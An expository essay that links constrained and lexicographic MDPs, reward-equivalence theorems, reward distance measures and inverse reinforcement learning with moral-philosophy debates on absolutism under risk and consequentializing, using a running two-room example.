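A constrained MDP has one reward to maximize and one or more costs, with a cap on the expected total of each cost. Among policies that meet every cap, only the reward matters, so if a cap is 0.5, an expected cost of 0.1 is no better than 0.5.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses constrained MDPs to test Sutton's reward hypothesis. Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. Its expected cost may not exceed 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The best policy within the cap therefore takes each action with probability 0.5.

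Like any other random policy, this even mixture can't be uniquely optimal under a scalar reward. If a designer subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost, the mixture is optimal only when λ = 1, and then every other policy is optimal too.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, all strategies do equally well, but the opponent could exploit any strategy that doesn't do the same. An algorithm for constrained MDPs therefore has to keep adjusting λ in response to the policy. In his simulation of a one-state problem, the policy settled on the right mixture when λ changed much faster than the policy did. When λ changed more slowly than the policy, as in nearly all the published two-speed methods, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

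Constraints break both independence and continuity, while lexical priorities break only continuity. In the example, always taking the risky action exceeds the cap, so it is worse than always taking the safe action. Independence implies that an even mix of the two is also worse than always taking the safe action, but under the cap the mix is better. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed Markov rewards cannot express the wider class of goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. This class includes constrained MDPs.

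The right behavior can even depend on where the agent might have started. Szepesvári gives an example that fits the two rooms. In x, the agent can stay, with a reward and cost of 0, or move to y, with a reward and cost of 1. In y, it can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Expected cost is capped at 0, and only the first step counts because γ = 0.

| Chance of starting in x | Best probability of moving from x |
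|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

An agent in x has the same actions and the same prospects in every row, but what it would have saved in y partly offsets its move. Since the best probability changes from row to row, no policy based on the current state is optimal for every distribution of starting states.

With n caps, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. Szepesvári points out that designers may still object to this randomness, because a company can't easily justify letting chance decide what each customer sees. But checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of caps is NP-hard. In the proof, each state is a point on a map, and the caps require the agent to visit every other point exactly once before returning to its starting point. Finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem.

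### Storing the remaining budget

Enlarging the state solves part of the problem. Suppose the agent chooses between the risky and safe actions ten times, with a total cap of 5 and no discounting. If the state records the remaining budget, the designer can penalize any risky action that would exceed it. The agent then takes the risky action five times and earns 5, which is the highest expected reward possible under the cap, and it does so without randomizing.

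But the budget limits the cost of every history, while the original cap limits only the average. With one choice and a cap of 0.5, the budget rules out the risky action, which has a cost of 1, so the agent gets a reward of 0 instead of 0.5. Similarly, a budget of 5 that the agent may never exceed rules out an action with a 1% chance of a cost of 100, even though its expected cost is 1.

A record of the past also can't show whether a policy keeps an average under a cap, because the average includes histories that didn't happen. An agent that starts in x has no record of how far under the cap it would have stayed if it had started in y. No reward on the enlarged states can make the even mixture uniquely optimal, either.

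Penalties, caps and lexical priorities can lead an agent to different choices. Suppose the agent can stay for a reward of 0 with no risk, move carefully for a reward of 1 with an injury risk of 0.0005, or move fast for a reward of 5 with an injury risk of 0.01.

| Rule | Choice among all three | Choice if staying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Move carefully | Move carefully |
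| Infinite penalty | Stay | Careful and fast moves tie |
| Cap of 0 on risk | Stay | Nothing is allowed |
| Cap of 0.01 on risk | Move fast | Move fast |
| Lexical priority | Stay | Move carefully |

Shakerinava and colleagues make a similar comparison for an agent whose shortest route crosses a dangerous area. A lexical priority or a cap of 0 makes the agent walk around the area, while a finite penalty can let the agent cross part of it.

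### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. But courts are rarely certain that a defendant is guilty, so an absolutist also has to decide how much risk of punishing the innocent is acceptable.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) discuss a case in which killing a skier would save several people whose lives the skier is endangering, perhaps unintentionally. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to every theory with lexical priorities and considers three ways to handle risk.

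If an absolutist forbade any act with a nonzero chance of being a violation, courts could never convict anyone, because any defendant might be innocent. If breaking promises were absolutely wrong, the same rule would forbid practically every act, because it might break a promise the agent has forgotten. Lexicographic rewards are similarly strict whenever a safer option exists, since they compare reward only when risks are equal. Two real options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the reward entry would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention one earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each criterion, which gives less important criteria more influence.

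If the prohibition instead applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies.

A threshold seems more reasonable but has odd consequences when acts are combined. Suppose the greatest acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and each of two defendants has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The court may convict either defendant, whether or not it convicts the other. If it convicts both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which exceeds the threshold. Huemer objects that two acts can't be wrong together if each is permissible regardless of the other.

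A risk threshold is also hard to derive from a value function. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should seemingly outweigh a larger risk. A limit on the good that one act can do would produce a threshold. If no act can gain more than 1 and a violation subtracts 1,000, the agent never accepts a risk above 0.001 in one act.

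Huemer prefers to give the prohibition a finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a violation, which amounts to a finite penalty. This avoids the problem of the two defendants because the expected values of separate acts add together. With a penalty of 1,000, two acts that each gain 1 and carry a 0.0008 probability of a violation are worth 0.2 each and 0.4 together. But the prohibition is no longer absolute. Ten thousand such acts would cause eight violations on average, and the agent would still perform them all for an expected net gain of 2,000.

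One of several defenses of absolutism that Huemer considers is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that convicting both defendants is wrong even though convicting either alone would be fine. He replies that this would forbid almost any large justice system. If courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below 0.005%, one thousandth of the threshold in this example, they would still expect to punish about 50 innocent people in a million convictions at nearly that risk. It is also unclear whose past acts should count. If each juror's own record matters, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger proof in the next trial.

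Another defense limits the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. In Huemer's example, the limit is 10% and a soldier is trying to end a war. He may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, but he may destroy a city chosen at random from ten, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

The doctrine of double effect offers a defense based on intentions. In its absolute form, it forbids intentional harm to innocent people but can permit harm that is only a foreseen side effect. People might be certain of their intentions even when they are uncertain about results. Huemer replies that a person can intend to harm someone without knowing whether they are innocent, so the question about risk remains.

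Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance under risk. According to Smith, he combines lists of utilities with a rule that lets people ignore sufficiently small risks. Someone would then be allowed to drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache medicine despite a tiny risk of a fatal accident, even if no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

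Smith shows that what such a rule permits can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If people may ignore risks below one in 5 million, they may give a friend a pill from the pile. With ten poisoned pills, the risk of death is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if taking each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of one in 10 million, and people may ignore all ten. Ordinary and lexicographic expected utility don't have this problem, because splitting an outcome leaves the averages unchanged.

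Recording full histories splits outcomes in this way. Under a fixed plan, thirty steps with the unreliable door can produce about 2.1 billion different histories, counting both starting rooms. If they are all equally likely, each history's probability falls below the threshold, and the agent has no outcomes left to base a decision on. Smith proposes ignoring risks based on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is, and still weighing the remaining outcomes by their probabilities.

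## When two reward functions are the same objective

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank the other policies differently, as in the example with the penalty of 5 for each stay in y. So whether a state-only reward can replace an action-dependent one without enlarging the states depends on how much the replacement must preserve. Under a lenient standard, two rewards are the same objective if they have the same optimal policies in one environment. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies the same way in that environment, and the strictest requires this whatever the transition probabilities are.

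### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Three kinds of change leave the policy ordering alone. The simplest is positive scaling. If every reward doubles, so does every return.

For potential shaping, the designer picks a number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state and sets

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

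Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to cross certain force fields depends only on the two endpoints. If the task never ends, the potential is bounded, and γ is below 1, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every history that starts in s₀ then loses exactly Φ(s₀), so every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists this result among the basic properties of shaping.

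Suppose the potential is 0 in x and 10 in y, with γ = 0.9:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in x | 0 | 0 |
| Move from x to y | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in y | 0 | −1 |
| Move from y to x | 1 | −9 |

The agent now loses 9 whenever it leaves y, but it should still always move, because every policy's expected return falls by 5. The expected return of always moving falls from 10 to 5, and that of always staying falls from 0 to −5.

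Designers use extra rewards as hints to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to hints that don't come from a potential. For example, suppose a designer wants the agent to settle in y and pays 1 for each stay there. As a hint, she adds 5 for each move from x to y. Staying in y is worth 10, but an agent in y that keeps walking out and back earns about 23.7. A potential that gives the same hint of 5 also charges about 5.6 for leaving y, which removes the profit from walking in circles. (Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that it has the same effect on an agent's updates as different initial value estimates.)

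If the task ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and it can depend on where the agent finishes. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore requires terminal states to have zero potential. This is also why adding a constant to every reward is sure to preserve the objective only if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 at every step is shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere, which breaks the requirement at terminal states.

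Redistribution over next states changes R(s,a,s') but keeps its average for each state and action. Suppose the door is unreliable and an attempt to move succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 per attempt then gives every policy the same expected return as a reward of 1.25 per success. Impossible transitions can have any reward. In the original two rooms, choosing to stay in x never leads to y, so a reward of a million for that transition would not affect any policy's return.

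Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer wants to add a term to any reward in any environment without ever changing the optimal policies, the term has to be potential shaping. The two rooms show why. Suppose F is such a term, and add it to the zero reward. Every policy was optimal before, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. Let V(s) be the return that all policies then share from s. Going from s to s' and carrying on gives

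V(s) = F(s,a,s') + γV(s').

So F(s,a,s') = V(s) − γV(s'), which is shaping with Φ = −V.

The original result assumes that the designer knows nothing about which transitions are possible. Jenner and colleagues prove it for a designer who knows that some transitions can't happen, such as jumps across a grid. Their proof assumes only that if a state might lead to either of two others, different actions might lead to each. They also give a quick check that works in the two rooms. A term is shaping if any two two-step routes with the same start and end have the same discounted total. In the example above, staying in x and then moving adds 0 + 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, and moving first and then staying adds 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.

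### Nothing else preserves the ordering

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically in an environment if and only if scaling, shaping and redistribution, in any order, turn one into the other.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. The transition probabilities and discount factor γ must be the same for both rewards, and the proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state, including stochastic ones.

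Two reward functions can rank all deterministic policies the same way but give a different ranking once random policies are included. Suppose moving from x gives a reward of 1 and moving from y gives 1.1. Raising 1.1 to 1.2 doesn't change the order of the four deterministic policies. But a policy that always moves from x, and moves from y with probability 0.003, gets about 0.557 under the lower reward, which is more than the 0.55 from going to x and staying there. Under the higher reward it gets about 0.560, which is less than the 0.6 that going to x and staying there now gets.

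The proof weights each reward by how often the policy earns it, using the same ρ values as Abel and colleagues' linear program. The two rooms have four of these weights, which must satisfy two equations, one for each room, because the agent can only leave a room as often as it has arrived. The policies therefore fill a two-dimensional region. If two weighted sums rank every point of such a region identically, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which accounts for scaling.

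In the two rooms, the only changes to the reward that shift every policy's return by the same constant are those controlled by Φ(x) and Φ(y). The reward R(s,a) has four numbers, so it can change along four dimensions. Only two of these can affect how policies compare, and Φ(x) and Φ(y) control the other two. Skalse and Abate's general proof counts dimensions in the same way, but also includes redistribution.

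As long as every state stays reachable, two rewards that produce the same ranking from one starting state also agree with each other from any other starting state, though the ranking itself can change with the starting state.

Two reward functions can produce different orderings and still share an optimal policy, as the penalty for staying in y shows. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) cites the theorem in a proof about training a few policies to cover many tasks, and concludes that the optimal policies of two tasks "necessarily differ", which doesn't follow from a difference in ordering.

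The lenient standard permits much broader changes. The designer can choose any value ψ(s) for each state. She then sets each action's average reward so that this reward plus γ times the average ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) if the action was optimal and is less than ψ(s) otherwise. With ψ = 10 in both rooms, moving must give an average reward of 1, and staying can give any average below 1. Setting ψ = 0 in every state gives the earlier construction that penalizes every departure from a policy.

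### Two-room rewards as points on a plane

Since shaping doesn't matter to the ordering, a designer can use it to put every two-room reward R(s,a) into a form where staying pays nothing. She sets the potential of each room to the return from staying there forever and adds the shaping term. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for moving become

m_x = R(x, move) + 9R(y, stay) − 10R(x, stay)

m_y = R(y, move) + 9R(x, stay) − 10R(y, stay).

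Here m_x is what an agent in x gains by moving to y and staying there forever instead of staying in x forever. By the theorem, two nonzero pairs (m_x, m_y) give the same policy ordering exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other.

| Reward | m_x | m_y | Only optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per move | 1 | 1 | Always move |
| The shaped version above | 1 | 1 | Always move |
| 1 per move, −5 per stay in y | −44 | 51 | Always move |
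| 2 for moving from x, −5 for moving from y | 2 | −5 | Go to y and remain |
| 1 per step in y | 9 | −9 | Go to y and remain |
| −1 per move | −1 | −1 | Always stay |

Sharing an optimal policy is a looser condition than sharing a direction. For example, always moving is the only optimal policy everywhere in the wedge of the plane where m_x + 0.9m_y and m_y + 0.9m_x are both positive.

### When the reward doesn't need actions

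Suppose the designer keeps the states fixed and asks whether an action-dependent reward R(s,a) has the same policy ordering as some state-only reward. The theorem yields a test. (The test is a deduction from the theorem, not a result that Skalse and Abate present.)

Suppose there is such a state-only reward, R₀(s). Then scaling, shaping and redistribution turn R₀ into R. Redistribution allows the designer to replace Φ(s') in the shaping term with its average over next states, so for some positive c,

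R(s,a) = cR₀(s) − Φ(s) + γE[Φ(s')|s,a].

The first two terms depend only on the state. Calling them g(s) gives

R(s,a) = g(s) + γE[Φ(s')|s,a].

Conversely, if R has this form for some g and Φ, then it differs from the state-only reward g(s) + Φ(s) only by a shaping term, so the two rewards have the same policy ordering.

One action may earn a higher reward than another in the same state only if the difference matches where the two actions lead. If a red door and a blue door lead to the same room, a reward function that gives a higher reward for choosing red violates this condition.

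Most rewards fail the test if the agent has a choice of actions. Specifying R(s,a) takes |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Specifying g and Φ takes only 2|S|, and one of these is redundant because raising Φ by a constant everywhere has the same effect as raising g by γ times that constant. So the rewards that pass the test form a space of at most 2|S| − 1 dimensions. With four states and three actions, that is at most 7 out of 12.

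In the two rooms it is 3 out of 4, which leaves a single condition. Moving from x must give γ[Φ(y) − Φ(x)] more reward than staying in x, and moving from y must give γ[Φ(x) − Φ(y)] more reward than staying in y. These two amounts add up to zero, and any two amounts that do so meet the condition, because the designer can choose Φ(y) − Φ(x) to match.

A reward of 1 for every move fails the test because the rewards for moving from x to y and back sum to 2, not 0. A reward of 1 for moving from x to y and −1 for moving back passes, although it depends on actions. It orders policies the same way as a state-only reward of 1/9 for each step in y, because every policy's expected return is 5/9 higher under the state-only reward.

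The answer can be different if only the optimal policy matters. A reward of 2 for moving from x and −5 for moving from y fails the test because the sum is −3. But its only optimal policy is to go to y and stay there, and a state-only reward that is higher in y has the same optimal policy. Always moving fails even this weaker standard, because no state-only reward makes it uniquely optimal.

Folding makes the failing rewards pass by changing the state space. The next state now records the previous state and action, so its potential can differ for every action. The designer can set Φ to R(s,a)/γ in each state that records s and a, and to 0 in the starting states. Then γE[Φ(s')|s,a] equals R(s,a), so R passes with g = 0. The matching state-only reward is Φ, which gives R(s,a)/γ one step late, as in the folding construction.

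Some action-dependent rewards in the enlarged model fail too. Suppose that, in the model whose four merged states record the room and whether the agent has just moved, a move earns a reward of 1 only if the previous action was a stay. From x, moving always leads to one enlarged state and staying always leads to another, whatever the agent did before. The test therefore requires the extra reward for moving to be the same after a stay as after a move, but it is 1 after a stay and 0 after a move. The designer would have to record two actions instead of one.

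### The same ordering in every environment

Whether an action-dependent reward matches a given state-only reward depends on the transition probabilities, much as the right state-only reward for Alice's two buttons depended on the building. If the actions "move" and "stay" swapped effects, the reward of 1 for "move" in x and −1 for "move" in y would still pass the test, but the matching state-only reward would favor x instead of y.

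No state-only reward can match an action-dependent one in every environment. If actions don't affect where the agent goes, any state-only reward gives all policies the same return. But some policies will still get a higher return than others if the reward is higher for one action than another in some reachable state.

Two rewards can rank policies the same way in every environment even when scaling and shaping can't turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state earns anything. The first reward pays 1 if that action leads back to the same state and 0.5 if it leads to a second state. The other reward swaps the two amounts. Whatever the transition probabilities are, both rewards pay a positive average amount for this action and nothing for anything else, so both rank policies by how often they take it, with later times discounted. Scaling and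 shaping can't turn one reward into the other because they don't depend on the transition probabilities, while the ratio between the two averages does.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a still stricter standard, under which two rewards must give the same ranking of all lotteries over histories that start in the same state, including lotteries that no policy could produce in a given environment. As expected, two rewards meet this standard if and only if they differ only by scaling and shaping.

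### Measuring the distance between rewards

A reward that a system learns from people will rarely be exactly equivalent to the intended one, so researchers want to know how far off it is. Comparing the raw numbers can make the difference look larger or smaller than it is. In the two rooms, the shaped reward for leaving y is −9 instead of 1, but the ordering is the same as under the original reward. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 per move produce opposite orderings even though they are almost equal.

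EPIC, a distance measure that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this by choosing a standard representative for all the rewards that shaping can turn into one another, then comparing the representatives in a way that ignores scale. Jenner and colleagues, who include Gleave, point out that EPIC evaluates rewards even on transitions known to be impossible, so the distance can be unreasonably large. They propose using the version with the smallest sum of squared rewards over possible transitions as the representative. For a reward of 1 per move, that version gives 0.5 for each move and −0.5 for each stay.

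STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, dates from 2023 and also removes redistribution. It fixes some policy, computes the return V(s) from following it, and replaces the reward with

E[R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] − V(s).

It then divides by a measure of overall size and computes a distance between the results. In the two rooms, if the fixed policy is always to stay, the formula gives the pair (m_x, m_y), with 0 for staying. Dividing each pair by its length puts it on a circle of radius 1. The reward of 1 per move is about 1.41 away from a reward of 1 per step in y, on a scale where equivalent rewards are 0 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart.

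The choice of policy and distance affects such numbers, but every STARC measure has the same two guarantees. Switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high may lose true reward. This loss, as a fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For at least one such switch, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

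In the example, a reward of 1 per step in y gives always staying and always moving the same expected return of 5. In the worst case, a designer guided by this reward could switch from always moving to always staying and lose the full return of 10 under the reward for moving.

### What behavior reveals about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a reward from behavior, so no amount of data can distinguish two rewards that would produce the same behavior. Which rewards produce the same behavior depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

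If the agent is optimal, an observer who sees every optimal action in every state can determine which policies are optimal, but not how the reward function ranks the rest. In the two-room example, an agent that always moves could have any reward function in the wedge described earlier.

An agent's mistakes provide information about its reward. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, makes an action's probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s,a)), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the reward is 1 per move and β = 1, the agent moves 73% of the time in each room. An observer who knows β can infer that, in both rooms, moving is worth 1 more than staying. This determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and therefore the whole policy ordering. If she wrongly assumes that β is 0.5, she infers a reward of 2 per move, which gives the same ordering. She can also infer the ordering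 under the model in which agents receive a bonus for randomness, even if she is wrong about the size of the bonus.

Other errors matter more because they can make an observer rank policies in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the correct optimal policies as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes optimal actions most often. But suppose the true reward is 1 per move, and a person moves 60% of the time in state x and 90% of the time in state y. The observer correctly concludes that always moving is best, but wrongly concludes that moving to y and staying there is worse than never moving.

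The observer also has to know the discount factor. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. Under her assumption, the following reward fits the behavior of the 73% mover perfectly:

| Action | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in x | −1 |
| Move from x | −890 |
| Stay in y | 109 |
| Move from y | 1,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.89, this reward function is a reward of 1 per move after shaping with a large potential. At 0.9, the potentials no longer cancel, and the best policy is to go to y and stay there.

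In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct discount factor would lead to an almost correct reward, but left the question for later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that with even a small error in the assumed discount factor, some rewards that fit the behavior equally well are the maximum STARC distance apart, unless actions have no effect on transitions. A corresponding result holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

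These are worst cases. An observer who preferred small rewards would be unlikely to choose the one in the table. Restricting the possible rewards in advance also helps, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. For example, if only one transition can earn a reward, no two candidates differ by shaping, so the argument about the discount factor no longer applies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that watching an agent in several environments can also narrow the possibilities.

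Another common source of data is people's choices between short stretches of behavior. The standard way of learning from these choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within each stretch. But people may also consider where each stretch leaves the agent, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. For example, someone who doesn't enjoy vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for the sake of future health.

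Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the rewards so far to the future reward she expects from the final state, which is that state's value. They prove that the standard method learns each state's value plus a constant, instead of its reward, if the data consist of comparisons between single steps from the same state and these comparisons link all the states.

The learned reward differs from potential shaping, even when shaping uses value as its potential. Shaping rewards the agent when value rises and penalizes it when value falls again. The learned reward gives the agent the full value on every step, so an agent can gain reward by staying in a state that is useful only for reaching other states.

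In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent can reach a goal with a large reward M only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to a common state that gives no reward and usually takes a long time to leave. The best policy keeps going back to the goal. Under the learned reward, the agent instead stays in the intermediate state forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. This happens even if only a little value is mixed into the reward, as long as leaving the common state is slow enough and M is large enough. They prove this only for their three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to stay in.

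## The same move in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers also use a version of folding. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, ranks outcomes by the total balance of pleasure over pain. Critics object that it can permit convicting an innocent man to avert a riot, or breaking a promise for a slight gain in happiness. A consequentialist can answer by counting the act as part of its outcome and ranking an outcome lower because it contains a broken promise, much as an enlarged state can have a low reward because its record contains a shove.

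Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. They take whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether acts are right, and treat it instead as relevant to how outcomes rank. James Dreier set out the method in *Structures of normative theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore restated it in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a purely mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. Shah's reward of 1 for each action that a policy prescribes works the same way.

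### A rule against lying

If a moral theory forbids lying absolutely, its consequentialist counterpart must treat lies as so bad that no benefit can outweigh one. For absolute rules, Dreier suggests giving violations lexical priority, as quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011). S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes the counterpart as assigning infinite disvalue to each agent's own lies. However, an infinite penalty makes all acts that carry any risk of lying equally bad, whether the risk is large or small.

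It matters whose lies count. Suppose Nora could tell a lie to spare a friend embarrassment, to stop two other people from lying, or to stop herself from telling five lies later. In each case the lie would increase total happiness. If the ranking puts the fewest lies first and happiness second, her best choice depends on which lies it includes:

| Lies that count | To spare a friend | To stop two other liars | To prevent five later lies of her own |
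|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Everyone's | Don't lie | Lie | Lie |
| Nora's | Don't lie | Don't lie | Lie |
| Nora's, at this moment | Don't lie | Don't lie | Don't lie |

Only the last ranking matches the absolute rule. It differs from person to person, an idea the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended in 1983, and also changes with time. Portmore and others defend the difference between people independently, by appealing to each person's special responsibility for their own conduct. Schroeder points out that many people will still find the resulting values hard to believe, because a lie Nora tells now has to be far worse than a similar lie told by someone else, or by her tomorrow.

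### What the counterpart might show

Portmore wants to keep the appeal of consequentialism while avoiding utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. People usually describe that appeal as the idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. He thinks a consequentialist theory that also forbids Nora's lie would be more plausible than either utilitarianism or the original rule.

Dreier instead argues in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) that a theory and its counterpart are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Jennie Louise (2004) holds that everyone is now under "the consequentialist umbrella", so the remaining dispute is whether values are the same for everyone or relative to the agent.

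Other philosophers use the method as a tool. Seth Lazar (2017) consequentializes his theory of duties so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people are unsure of the facts. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele use similar models but acknowledge that these misrepresent or obscure the reasons behind the verdicts.

Schroeder shows that Portmore's argument conflicts with Dreier's. On Dreier's view, "the best outcome" means little more than "the outcome most worthy of choice". It is then true by definition that people are permitted to bring about the best outcome, so this can't be an advantage of consequentialism. A consequentialist version of a theory also can't be more plausible than the original if it is the same theory in different notation.

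The same method works for other moral theories. A Kantian holds that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity. Someone could add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure, and the result would be a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Dreier accepts that such translations work in every direction, and concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant.

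### Theories with no counterpart

Dreier's argument works only if every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown denies this, although he tries to make consequentializing as easy as possible. He doesn't require that good outcomes explain why acts are right, and he lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximize. Consequentialism still has some content under this definition, because there might be nothing that people ought to maximize. Similarly, eighteenth-century chemists defined phlogiston as the substance that burning releases, but no such substance exists.

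In Brown's definition, an outcome is an entire possible world. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the highest-ranked ones. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same set of worlds, the same options are right for both.
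- **No moral dilemmas.** Every choice includes at least one right option.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A rule against one's own lies violates agent neutrality. Given a world in which only Nora lies and a world in which only Carl lies, Nora ought to choose the world in which Carl lies, and Carl ought to choose the other. A consequentializer can respond by ranking pairs, each consisting of a world and the person choosing. But no choice requires comparing a world from Nora's position with a world from Carl's, so the theory doesn't settle how those pairs compare. Many rankings therefore fit the theory, and Brown concludes that there is no single thing everyone ought to maximize. His objection assumes that exactly one ranking must fit. A defender might reject that assumption, since the unsettled comparisons don't affect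 what anyone ought to do.

A theory that forbids every violation of a right creates a moral dilemma when someone can't avoid violating one. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas aren't plausible, so he doesn't need counterparts for them. Martin Peterson (2010) instead proposes a circular ranking, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then ranks below another, which makes every option wrong, but the ranking is no longer transitive.

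Brown's example of a failure of dominance is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the highest available total well-being. Suppose two options produce 100 and 80. If a third produces 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the third instead produces 60, the threshold is 80 and the first two options are both right, so no fixed ranking gives the correct verdicts in both cases.

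Portmore's own attempt to leave people some freedom has the same problem. In one of his cases, you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while each of two strangers needs only one. Most people think you may either keep the pills or give them away. Portmore describes a theory, Schefflerian utilitarianism, that permits both choices by using two rankings. The first counts only benefits to other people, and the second counts everyone's but gives yours ten times the weight. An option is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

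| Option | Benefit to others | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both pills | 0 | 10 |
| Give both away | 2 | 2 |
| Relieve your pain and one stranger's | 1 | 11 |

If only the first two options are available, both are right. Adding the third makes keeping the pills wrong, but giving them away is still right, so the theory violates dominance.

Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, because they show that it rules something out. They also narrow Dreier's claim. Anyone defending it has to either argue that each resistant theory is implausible or accept rankings that vary with the person or the available options.

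### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dreier also needs the premise that two theories with the same verdicts don't really disagree. Schroeder notes that even Portmore rejects this premise. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist (who derives morality from agreement between people) might permit exactly the same acts but disagree about why they are right.

The explanations can affect what people would later believe. Suppose a believer thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If she became convinced that God wanted people to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, but the utilitarian wouldn't.

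Dreier's defense begins with an example from John Rawls, who held that equality helps make an act right but doesn't make its outcome good. Suppose someone else says that equality makes outcomes good, and therefore helps make acts right. If equality influences choices in the same way in both theories, Dreier thinks the two people disagree only about the word "good". He suspects that we have no concept of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose.

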